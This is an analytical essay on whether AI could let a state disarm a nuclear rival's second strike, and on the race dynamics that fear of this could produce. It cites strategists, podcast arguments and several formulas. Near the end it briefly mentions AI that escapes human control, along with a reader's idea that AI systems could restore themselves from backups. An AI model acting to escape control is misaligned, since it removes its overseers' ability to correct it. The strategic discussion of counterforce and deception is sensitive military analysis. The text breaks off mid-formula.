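# Superintelligence and nuclear deterrence: whether AI could defeat a second strike, and how far nuclear history is a guide

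## How the threat of retaliation deters, and what could defeat it

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons. Between great powers, it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after suffering a nuclear attack. As long as both sides have that ability, neither can expect to gain by striking first. If one side lost it, the other could make threats or attack with much less fear of retaliation.

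Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, became part of the debate over nuclear deterrence because finding hidden weapons, breaking into command networks and intercepting missiles all depend partly on processing information. A state well ahead in AI might solve these problems before its rivals could respond. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if retaliation stays secure, even a very large lead in AI would still leave firm limits on what one nuclear power could impose on another.

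### First and second strikes

Deterrence can work by denial, which means persuading an opponent that an attack would fail, or by punishment, which means persuading the opponent that the harm from retaliation would outweigh any gain. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on punishment, because no state can reliably stop a large missile attack.

In the 1950s many Western writers assumed that retaliation was automatic once both sides had the bomb. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that a state needs "a capability to strike second" to deter an attack, and that the number of weapons it has before the attack is a poor guide to what it would have left. One journalist had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter put the chance of one bomber surviving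 at about one in a million, even if the ten stood at separate bases in shelters that could withstand anything short of a hit that put them inside the crater. Any bomber in the air at the time would still have to get past air defences that were already on alert.

A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy all, or nearly all, of a rival's nuclear weapons before they can be used. It is the extreme case of counterforce, which means targeting an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, publicly proposed a broader version of counterforce. In *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*, McNamara (1962) argued that if Moscow attacked NATO with nuclear weapons, the United States should aim to destroy the enemy's military forces and not its civilian population. He soon played this idea down. Five years later, in *"Mutual Deterrence"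 Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, McNamara (1967) said that deterrence rested on the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor "even after absorbing a surprise first strike". When two states both have this ability against each other, the result is mutual assured destruction, or MAD. MAD results from the two arsenals and can hold whether or not either government wants it.

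Disarming a nuclear power is hard for physical reasons. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), the political scientist Daryl Press lists three: nuclear weapons are small and so easy to hide, each is so destructive that an attacker must find nearly all of them, and missiles make them easy to deliver. His larger argument is that computing, better guidance and better sensors are weakening the advantages of easy hiding and easy delivery.

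### Submarines, land missiles and bombers

States protect their nuclear weapons in different ways. Ballistic missile submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles and survive by hiding at sea. Some land-based missiles sit in silos, which are underground and reinforced, but an enemy can map their locations in peacetime. Others ride on mobile launchers, which are trucks or similar vehicles that survive by moving and hiding. Bombers are exposed on their runways and must take off in time to survive, though a government can recall them after take-off, unlike missiles.

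In *World nuclear forces*, the yearly count from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and the rest were awaiting dismantlement. The stockpiles divide as follows.

| State | On submarines | On land-based missiles | On aircraft | Short-range or other stored weapons | Stockpile |
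|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 928 | 1,092 | 586 | 1,794 | 4,400 |
| United States | 1,895 | 800 | 805 | 200 | 3,700 |
| China | 72 | 509 | 20 | 19 | 620 |
| France | 240 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 0 | 0 | 105 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 104 | 48 | 26 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 126 | 36 | 8 | 170 |
| Israel | 10 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The columns show warheads assigned to each kind of force, many of which are in storage. Israel's submarine weapons are cruise missiles on diesel-electric boats. North Korea's only operational nuclear-capable missiles are on land. All the figures are estimates, some much firmer than others. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a parallel count for the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the American total rests on data the government has declassified, while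 most nuclear states disclose almost nothing.

A breakthrough against one kind of force would therefore hurt some states far more than others. Britain relies on submarines alone, and France keeps more than four-fifths of its warheads on them. The United States keeps about half of its stockpile on submarines, and China about 12 per cent. China depends much more on land-based missiles, and has about 130 mobile launchers for intercontinental ones. Russia also has mobile launchers, but the United States has none. Winter-Levy says this is partly because the American public would not accept nuclear missiles on its roads.

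The number of submarines at sea matters more than the number in the fleet, because a submarine in port is a fixed target. The United States has 14 ballistic missile submarines, Russia 13, China six, and Britain and France four each. Kristensen and Korda estimate that two of the American boats are in long-term maintenance at any time and that one or two more are usually undergoing other work. Britain always keeps at least one boat on patrol, normally just one, carrying about 40 warheads.

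Nuclear states also differ in how quickly they can launch. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. High alert makes it possible to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This lets a state use silo missiles that would not survive the attack, but its leaders must decide within minutes, relying on the sensors. Pakistan stores its warheads apart from the missiles that would carry them, and China and India do the same with most of theirs. Separate storage lowers the risk of an accidental launch, but the weapons cannot be fired at short notice.

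### Three ways to defeat retaliation

A state can retaliate only if its weapons survive the attack, someone decides to use them and gets the order through, and the weapons then penetrate the enemy's defences. These are among the six hurdles Wohlstetter listed in 1958. He pointed out that the attacker can study how its opponent performs at each one and choose when to strike.

Lalwani's account of how a state could lose its second strike follows the same sequence. An attacker could destroy the weapons, which requires knowing where all the submarines and mobile launchers are. It could stop the launch order by disabling nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, people, procedures and communications a state uses to detect an attack and order a launch. Or it could intercept the weapons the victim launches.

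The first of these is the most demanding, and some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea, and that an attacker can find and sink each one with probability 0.95. If the outcomes are independent, so that the fate of one boat has no bearing on the fate of the others, the chance of sinking all ten is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of sinking each of ten submarines has a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one. If the chance for each submarine rises to 99 per cent, the chance of sinking all ten is about 90 per cent. The attacker needs about 99.9 per cent for each submarine to have a 99 per cent chance of sinking the whole fleet. An American submarine has room for 20 missiles, which carry four or five warheads each on average, so a single survivor could fire 80 to 100 warheads.

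The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that each submarine's survival is independent of the others'. Submarines in one fleet share a design, a noise signature and patrol habits, so a sensing method that exposes one may well expose them all. In the extreme case, a new method has a 95 per cent chance of working against the entire fleet and a 5 per cent chance of not working at all. Each submarine still has a 95 per cent chance of being sunk, and the expected loss is still nine and a half submarines. But the chance of losing all ten rises from 60 to 95 per cent, and adding more submarines would not reduce it.

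The same correlation makes failure worse for the attacker. If the outcomes were independent, a failed attack would most likely leave one submarine, but in the correlated case it leaves ten, all able to fire. The attacker's decision then depends on how far it trusts a single method that it has never been able to test against the whole fleet at once. A decoy or a quieter propeller that defeats the method on one boat could defeat it on every boat. Correlation hardly matters for Britain, because it has only one submarine on patrol.

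An attacker does not have to rely on one route. Suppose the victim has 300 warheads ready for use. A first strike destroys 95 per cent of them and leaves 15. Damage to the command network keeps half of those from being launched, and missile defences stop 80 per cent of the rest:

300 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.5

One or two warheads arrive, on average. To get the same result from the first strike alone, the attacker would have to destroy 99.5 per cent of the arsenal. None of the three measures in the example is close to perfect, and the second and third would be nearly useless as a defence against 300 warheads arriving together. (Even so, the chance that no warhead at all gets through is only about 22 per cent, if each warhead's fate is independent.)

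The routes can also strengthen one another in ways that this multiplication leaves out. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack on command networks might be most useful for the delay it causes, which would give the attacker more time to hunt submarines and mobile launchers. A first strike that destroys most of an arsenal also helps missile defence, because it leaves a smaller and less well coordinated barrage to intercept. Lalwani expects American interceptors to cope with a lone missile but to do much worse against a barrage. Press likewise sees missile defence as a threat to retaliation mainly in combination with accurate weapons and better sensing, and does not expect it to become impenetrable. But the routes can also interfere with one another. A victim that notices intruders in its command network may conclude that an attack is coming, and may disperse its forces or fire before the rest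 of the plan is ready.

### How much retaliation is enough

Strategists have never agreed on whether an attack would count as a success if one or two retaliatory warheads still got through. The terms of the argument go back to the 1960s. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, a budget paper, distinguished assured destruction from damage limitation. Assured destruction was the "clear and unmistakable ability" to destroy Soviet or Chinese society even after a surprise attack. Damage limitation, which McNamara called "Damage Limiting", was the ability to reduce the harm an enemy could do, both by destroying its weapons and by defending against them.

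McNamara wanted the first without question and was willing to consider a modest amount of the second. He rejected a third option, a force that could keep American deaths very low against the heaviest possible Soviet attack, however Moscow responded. He thought it would be very expensive and probably infeasible. He estimated that with the forces planned for 1971, a Soviet attack on both military targets and cities could kill 30 to 45 per cent of Americans. If the United States struck first, the figure was still 28 per cent.

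McNamara also set a high standard for assured destruction. In the 1967 speech he calculated that 400 weapons of about a megaton each, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) had already asked, in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, whether the United States need only aim at cities and guarantee "small" damage, giving 10 million Russian dead as an example.

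Scholars who reason from MAD today usually think deterrence requires far less surviving force than McNamara did. They argue that a few surviving warheads are enough, because no political aim is worth the loss of several cities. On this view, an attacker that destroys 90 per cent of a large arsenal has gained nothing it can use. In China's case, the remaining tenth would be about 60 warheads. Kenneth Waltz, whose work is a starting point for *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026), held that the destructiveness of nuclear weapons makes governments cautious, and that leaders need only easy calculations to see how much they would lose in a nuclear war.

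Advocates of damage limitation argue that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If war comes anyway, a government that has cut the enemy's arsenal from 300 warheads to 15 has saved many of its own people. They add that being able to do this makes a state's threats more believable before any war begins. According to Winter-Levy, damage limitation has long been US government policy, while academic opinion leans towards mutually assured destruction (MAD). The main objection is that an adversary cannot tell a force built to limit damage from one built to disarm it. McNamara told President Johnson that each side seemed to view the other's forces as a potential first-strike threat.

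Part of the disagreement is about how likely retaliation must be, rather than how many cities it would destroy. Press describes optimists, who think even a small probability of terrible retaliation will stop most rational leaders, and pessimists, who think retaliation must be close to certain because deterrence has to hold against an enraged or desperate enemy in the middle of a war. No technical study can settle this, since what a leader would find unacceptable depends on the leader and the stakes, but the answer affects how much AI would have to achieve. If the optimists are right, an attacker would need near perfection on at least one route, or very good results on all three, to overturn deterrence. If the pessimists are right, a partial improvement that left both sides unsure how much would survive could make a crisis more dangerous.

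Nearly all nuclear-armed governments have sided with the pessimists when planning their own forces. For years China was the exception. It fielded a small, vulnerable arsenal and, in Press's account, maintained that assured retaliation was unnecessary. It has since changed course. Kristensen and Korda report the Pentagon's assessment that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields, begun near-continuous submarine patrols and deployed early-warning satellites that can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch.

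## Whether a lead in AI could disarm a nuclear rival: the two main views

Most people who argue that a lead in AI could disarm a nuclear power work on AI, and most who dispute it work on national security. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, regret that the two groups rarely talk. Neither side thinks any state could disarm a major nuclear power today. They disagree about which obstacles much more capable AI could overcome and how much warning the victim would have.

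### A century of weapons research in ten years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the first prominent case that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, in *Situational Awareness* (2024). His argument is based on the speed of research and doesn't depend on any particular weapon. Superintelligence would give a state billions of automated scientists and engineers. If the state put them to work on weapons, it might make a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that pace, a military would go from rifles and trenches to tank armies in a couple of years, and to nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles a couple of years after that.

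Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very fast.

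He then applies this to nuclear forces. Better sensors would find mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip across the border, locate the weapons and sabotage them. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He also allows for inventions nobody can describe yet, such as a way to switch off nuclear weapons from a distance.

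The Gulf War is good evidence about conventional armies but much weaker evidence about nuclear deterrents. The coalition could lose 31 tanks and still win decisively, but a nuclear attacker has no such margin for failure. Aschenbrenner's other example, an Iranian attack on Israel, has the same problem. By his account, the defenders stopped 99 per cent of 300 missiles, so about three got through. If those three had carried nuclear warheads, they could have destroyed three cities. That leaves the general argument that so much research would turn up some method that works. Winter-Levy accepted on 80,000 Hours that AI might invent methods no one can anticipate. That possibility is hard to refute, but also hard to test, because there is no design to examine.

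### Making a first strike affordable

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a more testable argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He relies on technologies that engineers already understand. A longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, assumes that by the mid-2030s AI can do most programming and routine office work, but not that it is superintelligent. Pimpale lists six things an attacker must achieve together. He thinks these requirements have protected deterrence because meeting them all would cost too much, not because physics rules them out.

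| Requirement | How cheaper engineering might help, according to Pimpale |
|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | Fast missiles fired from nearby submarines; cyberattacks that delay or confuse the warning |
| Find and destroy submarines | Radar and laser satellites, with underwater drones to follow what they detect |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | The same radar satellites |
| Destroy silos | Faster and more accurate missiles |
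| Intercept surviving missiles | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo, the moral reluctance to use nuclear weapons | Missiles accurate enough to carry very small warheads, which would cut deaths from millions to tens of thousands |

The taboo doesn't quite fit this list, because it is a prohibition rather than a harm to be weighed. Pimpale assumes that leaders would become less reluctant as the expected death toll fell, but some may object to any use of nuclear weapons.

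His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to neutralise a weapon divided by what that weapon cost the other side. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The ratio is 10, so the side that builds missiles can easily outbuild the side that builds interceptors. Now suppose one state has AI that does most of its design, systems integration and production, and its rival does not. The first state's costs fall and the rival's stay the same. If an interceptor drops to $100,000 while a missile still costs $1 million, the ratio becomes 0.1. Building more missiles, the traditional answer to missile defence, would then cost the rival ten times what the leading state would spend to stop them.

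Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. His main evidence is the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, and 21 to 22 per cent on administration, which includes finance, legal work and contracts. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on producing what they sell, which covers welding, assembly and launch operations as well as engineering, materials and parts from suppliers.

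These shares do not by themselves support a tenfold fall. Suppose AI made all research, development and administration free. (This is generous, since some of that money buys propellant and test hardware.) One company would still have 51 per cent of its costs and the other 31 per cent, so total costs would fall by these factors:

1 / 0.51 ≈ 2.0

1 / 0.31 ≈ 3.2

To get to ten, production costs would also have to fall by 68 to 80 per cent.

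Pimpale answers that suppliers' parts are expensive for the same reason. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, spread over a small number of units. He expects even larger savings on defence products, because their prices include a lot of compliance paperwork and the higher wages of staff with security clearances. A tenfold fall would be possible if most parts were like star trackers, but one component is weak evidence that they are, and some tests need real equipment and take time, however capable the AI. Pimpale also cites work by the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, though this ranking does not estimate how far costs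 would fall.

The scale of the project is another difficulty. Research is a large share of costs at a company that builds a few rockets a year, but the longer version of the argument requires about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Spread over that many units, a $10 billion development programme adds only $100,000 to the price of each. Most of the remaining price is manufacturing, where AI without robots helps least. Mass production would lower the unit price, but any state with enough factories could make the same saving, and Pimpale himself rates China's industrial capacity above America's.

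The example of the $100,000 interceptor assumes a hundredfold fall in cost. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million and the ratio to 1, while a threefold fall would leave the ratio above 3. A much richer attacker might be able to afford that. By Winter-Levy and Lalwani's figures, the American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's. At a ratio of 3, the United States could therefore buy an interceptor for every new Russian missile by spending about a fifth as large a share of its income as Russia did. It has no such advantage over China. Judging by the company accounts, AI could make these projects much cheaper by automating office work alone, but making an interceptor cheaper than a missile would probably also take the robot factories that Aschenbrenner assumes.

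### Everything at once, without a rehearsal

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI will improve sensors, cyberattacks and interceptors, but they doubt that these improvements would make a disarming first strike possible. An attacker would have to destroy hundreds of targets on land, in the air and at sea at nearly the same moment, because the victim could fire any weapons that survived the first explosions.

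Pimpale's partial answer is to attack without warning in peacetime, when most of an arsenal is in places the attacker already knows, such as silos, airfields, submarine ports and the garrisons where Russia and China keep their mobile launchers. Only a handful of submarines would be hard to find. But the attacker would have to build everything it needed without causing alarm, and Pimpale concedes that espionage could expose the plan. If the victim then sent out its launchers and submarines, the attacker would again have to search for them all.

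The attacker also cannot practise on the real systems, so a plan with thousands of steps would run in full for the first time on the day of the attack. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy pointed out that testing malware on a real nuclear command network might look like the start of a war. The attacker would have to use simulations, which are only as good as its knowledge of systems the other side keeps secret. A more capable AI could draw better conclusions from the available data, but it could not make up for data that nobody had collected.

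Many countermeasures are cheap. A government can hang netting over roads, build decoy launchers, make the real ones drive faster, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. None of these needs advanced AI, so a state far behind could still use them. They do not have to work perfectly, as long as they leave the attacker unsure. Pimpale agrees that preserving the ability to retaliate is usually much easier than defending against retaliation. But he expects the leading state to answer each countermeasure faster than its rival can invent new ones, and estimates that it could be ready to strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. Faster invention might help less against crude countermeasures, such as a few hundred more decoys, than against sophisticated ones if the attacker had to inspect or destroy each decoy.

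Finally, a leader would have to order the strike. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and then fire hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what nuclear war would look like but would find it much harder to picture life under a rival's superintelligence, so he expects the danger of striking to seem more real to them than the danger of holding back.

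A leader's caution would depend on what that leader fears losing. In the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay that takes a position between the two camps, one reader suggested that AI systems might accept the destruction of 99 per cent of their own side, because they could restore themselves from backups and rebuild. The essayist replied that the more damage an attacker is willing to absorb, the smaller the lead it needs, and that an authoritarian government would have fewer qualms than a democratic one. Trust in AI could also grow, so a president whose AI systems had been right about smaller matters for years might be easier to convince than one today.

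Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months. The threat could then arrive before the countermeasures. Even then, they expect testing, military bureaucracy and political doubts to slow the attacker.

### Deception and the limits of search

RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that computers cannot be counted on to lift the fog of war, however powerful they become. Lin (2025) explains Geist's two main reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book.

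One problem is that the data may be wrong. Sensors fail and enemies plant false reports, so an analyst needs some theory of which reports to discount. More data cannot fully supply that theory, because data about which reports are reliable may also be wrong.

Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Any set of sensor readings fits many possible arrangements of enemy forces, and the computer has to work out which one is real. Suppose satellites report 100 vehicles, and each could be a launcher or a decoy. The number of possible combinations is

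2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30

A computer that checked a billion billion combinations a second would take about 40,000 years to check them all. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more vehicles in the same time. This exhaustive search would be unnecessary if each real launcher gave off a distinctive signal, because the computer could then check the vehicles one at a time and finish almost at once. Geist's argument applies when the clues are ambiguous and depend on one another, so the computer cannot judge each vehicle separately.

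Lin points out that this argument describes the worst case, which may seldom arise in practice, and that an approximate answer often takes far less computing than the best one. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects more broadly that such arguments leave out additional resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. Winter-Levy raised Geist's argument on the podcast but was not sure he would go that far.

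Lin's two limits help an ordinary commander more than they help a state planning a disarming strike. An approximate answer that locates nine launchers out of ten would be excellent in most battles, but in a disarming strike it leaves the tenth able to fire. A defender can also deliberately create hard cases by moving launchers and decoys to confuse the search. Complexity limits what a computer can deduce from ambiguous data, so the attacker's best reply may be to collect better data instead. If one of Aschenbrenner's tiny drones could sit beside a launcher and report its position, the attacker would have much less to infer.

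Geist's argument about deception does not depend on complexity theory. He expects AI to be most useful to the state hiding its weapons. Lin notes that this state knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test countermeasures in its own simulations. Geist calls the tools of deception "fog-of-war machines". Another review, Karadeniz's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2025), describes them as systems that combine AI-generated deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. A state would need capable AI of its own to run them well, so they suit China better than Russia, which Pimpale expects to depend on open models several years behind the best. A state without good AI would have to rely more on nets and decoys.

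### Dominance that leaves the deterrent intact

A state with a lead in AI might get what it wanted from a nuclear rival without disarming it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* rates the chance of destroying a rival's whole arsenal as low, though it treats a first strike combined with missile defence as more plausible. It also describes ways to overpower a nuclear state without attacking its weapons.

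One is piecemeal coercion, often called salami-slicing, in which the leading state makes a series of demands, or carries out a series of deniable attacks on its rival's industry, each too small to justify nuclear war. A leader may tolerate a great deal of pressure and then react violently to something minor, and nobody knows in advance which demand will provoke that reaction. AI-written propaganda might lower that risk by convincing the rival's elite that a war over Taiwan, for example, would be unwinnable. According to the essay, such persuasion would probably work well on people without AI help, but much less well on leaders whose own AI systems check what they hear.

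A lead in AI could also weaken a rival through economic growth, which would be slower than a disarming strike and harder to answer with a nuclear threat. Aschenbrenner thinks a state with superintelligence and robot factories might grow by tens of per cent a year. At 30 per cent, its economy would be about 14 times larger after ten years, while a rival growing at 3 per cent would expand by about a third. The essay suggests that Russia, which has a huge arsenal but little AI industry, could lose its influence and eventually collapse politically without being attacked, as the Soviet Union did under the strain of an arms race. It argues that smaller nuclear powers would be even more vulnerable, both to this kind of decline and to a disarming strike. According to the essay, the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI to strengthen its forces.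 On this view, a deterrent gives a state time, but the time helps little unless the state can use it to develop or deploy AI.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply with the example of North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic output. That gap is far bigger than the one that would open between two equal economies if one grew at 30 per cent a year for ten years. Yet the two allies have had little success forcing North Korea to do anything it strongly opposes. Winter-Levy draws on Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, two leading theorists of deterrence, who held that contests between nuclear powers depend less on who is stronger than on who cares more and will run the greater risk. A state can threaten nuclear escalation to protect its territory or regime, however much richer its rival is.

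The example of North Korea is ambiguous. The country resisted American pressure for half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006, partly because its artillery threatened Seoul, and it has had China's support. Winter-Levy also mentions Vietnam and the Taliban, who defeated the United States without nuclear weapons. These cases show that wealth and technology often fail to produce obedience, but not how much nuclear weapons helped North Korea resist.

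North Korea also shows how little a deterrent protects beyond the regime. It has kept its government and its territory, but it is poor and has little influence abroad. The two sides may disagree less here than they seem to. Winter-Levy and Lalwani claim only that a nuclear state can refuse demands that threaten its core interests. In the essay's scenario, Russia gradually loses everything else, and no single act would make a nuclear threat believable.

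### The facts in dispute

Several of these disagreements depend on facts that people could check. One is whether AI lowers the cost of manufacturing as much as the cost of design. The prices of satellites, interceptors and underwater drones over the next few years will be better evidence of this than the accounts of two launch companies. Another is whether a quiet submarine or a well-hidden launcher gives off a signal that any sensor can detect at a useful distance. AI may be able to separate such a signal from the noise, but more computing will not help if sensors can't pick it up in the first place.

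A deterrent's survival also depends on whether crude countermeasures such as nets and decoys keep working as the attacker's AI improves. If they still fool much better systems, even a state far behind in AI can protect its deterrent. If they fail, the defender needs good AI too, and Russia and the smaller nuclear powers are in more danger than China.

Much also depends on whether the threatened state would notice. A hundred thousand interceptors in orbit would be hard to miss, although Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise orbital nuclear weapons as space data centres. Winter-Levy is more worried about software. The United States may already hold satellite images and intercepted signals that its analysts have no time to examine. If a new AI system could use them to locate mobile launchers, the United States would not have to build anything, and its rivals might not know they needed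 to respond.

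## The view that fear of being disarmed is itself the danger

A state can act as though it has lost its deterrent when it hasn't. If its leaders believe that a rival's AI can find their submarines, or soon will be able to, they may put their missiles on hair-trigger alert or strike first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that fears of a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis even if the fears were unjustified. On this view, proof that submarines can stay hidden would not remove the danger unless it convinced the governments that own them.

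### How fear can start a war

Thomas Schelling described the problem in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because the other might, or because the other might expect him to. Schelling worried that a temptation to strike first, too weak to cause an attack by itself, could grow as each side took the other's fear into account.

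A state's temptation to strike first depends on how much doing so would reduce its losses. Suppose it would lose 100 if its rival struck first, and 90 if it struck first and then suffered retaliation. Striking makes sense only if the state thinks the chance of an imminent attack is above 90 per cent. If better sensors and interceptors reduced the loss from retaliation to 20, any chance above 20 per cent would be enough. The rival can make the same calculation, so it would have more reason to expect an attack and therefore to launch one.

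Robert Jervis studied a slower process, the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. He argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Military AI is hard to classify as offensive or defensive, since a network that tracks submarines could protect a coastline or help to disarm an enemy. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore disagree about which is ahead, and both could enter a war expecting to win.

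Fear of the future can also lead to a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival growing stronger. (A pre-emptive attack responds to one thought to be imminent.) In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and some peaceful bargain would usually leave both better off. One of his answers was that a rising state cannot bind itself to honour today's bargain once it is strong enough to break it, which is known as the commitment problem. Robert Powell later argued that large, rapid shifts in power are especially dangerous for this reason.

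A simple example shows why speed matters. Two states dispute a territory worth 10 a year for ten years, and a war would cost each of them 10. Today each has an even chance of winning, so the declining state can expect this much from fighting:

0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40

Next year its chance of winning will fall to 10 per cent, and a war over the nine remaining years would be worth less than nothing to it:

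0.1 × 90 − 10 = −1

From then on, the rising state can take everything. Even if the rising state gave up the whole territory this year, the declining state would get only 10, so the declining state fights now for 40. Sharing the territory equally for ten years would give each state 50, but the rising state would have no reason to keep a promise to share.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans at all cognitive tasks. If governments think AGI will let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a motive to attack before a rival gets it, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise restraint. For the same reason, they might sabotage the rival's AI projects.

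Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would follow. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's AI programme. The two leading AI powers also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. The first reason looks the weakest, since the same paper quotes President Trump declaring that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues also think a government might risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly. By their account, Fearon himself expects that even superintelligence would struggle against a nuclear state's countermeasures. If he is right, power would shift much less than many people fear, but this would prevent a war only if the frightened government agreed with him.

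### The price of a first strike

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets out a formula for when a nuclear first strike would pay. Let p be the chance of disarming the rival, V the prize for succeeding, D the cost of retaliation and I the cost of the attack itself. An attack is then worth pV − (1 − p)D − I on average. Waiting preserves the status quo, which Tan counts as zero, so an attack pays only if

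V > (I + (1 − p)D) / p

The table uses D = 100 and I = 1. The middle column follows Tan's formula. The right-hand column changes one assumption, so that waiting carries a 50 per cent chance of losing 100 to the rival's first strike.

| Chance of disarming the rival | Prize needed if waiting is safe | Prize needed if waiting is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 910 | 410 |
| 50% | 102 | 2 |
| 90% | 12 | None |
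| 99% | 2 | None |

The cost of retaliation acts as a brake on a first strike, but the brake weakens quickly as the chance of success approaches certainty. Fear weakens it too. For a state with an even chance of success, fear cuts the prize needed from 102 to 2, which is about as much as raising its chance of success to 99 per cent would do. A state with only a 10 per cent chance still needs a prize of 410. The weakest states therefore have the most to fear but little reason to attack a rival's arsenal, and their fear is more likely to change how they handle their own weapons. (Few leaders, of course, would treat the loss of their cities as one more cost to be averaged.)

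Tan argues that the race to AGI lacks this brake. Here the catastrophe is an AI that escapes human control, which would harm both states whichever one built it. If p is now the chance that the AI is safe, the state that deploys it first can expect pV − (1 − p)D − I. The other gets none of the prize and still expects to lose (1 − p)D. Since both states face the same expected harm, going first is better than coming second whenever V is greater than I/p. With p = 0.5 that threshold is 2, however large D is. Yet the first state should expect a net loss from deploying the AI unless the prize exceeds 102. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

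The loser gets nothing in this example because Tan expects the winner to dominate it completely, with no second strike to fear. The writers in the previous section dispute whether AI could bring that about. In Tan's full model, the loser keeps a share S of the prize, and the threshold becomes I / ((1 − 2S)p). If the loser keeps a quarter, the threshold rises from 2 to 4. If it keeps two-fifths, the threshold is 10, and at one half there is no reason to hurry. A secure deterrent would probably let the loser keep its territory and government, so S would be above zero. But a threshold of 4 or 10 is still far below 102, so the ability to retaliate would restore only part of the restraint.

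The model also assumes that if one state holds back, the other will go ahead. Suppose instead that the rival holds back too with probability w, and that mutual restraint preserves the status quo. If the loser gets nothing, the threshold becomes

V > (I + w(1 − p)D) / p

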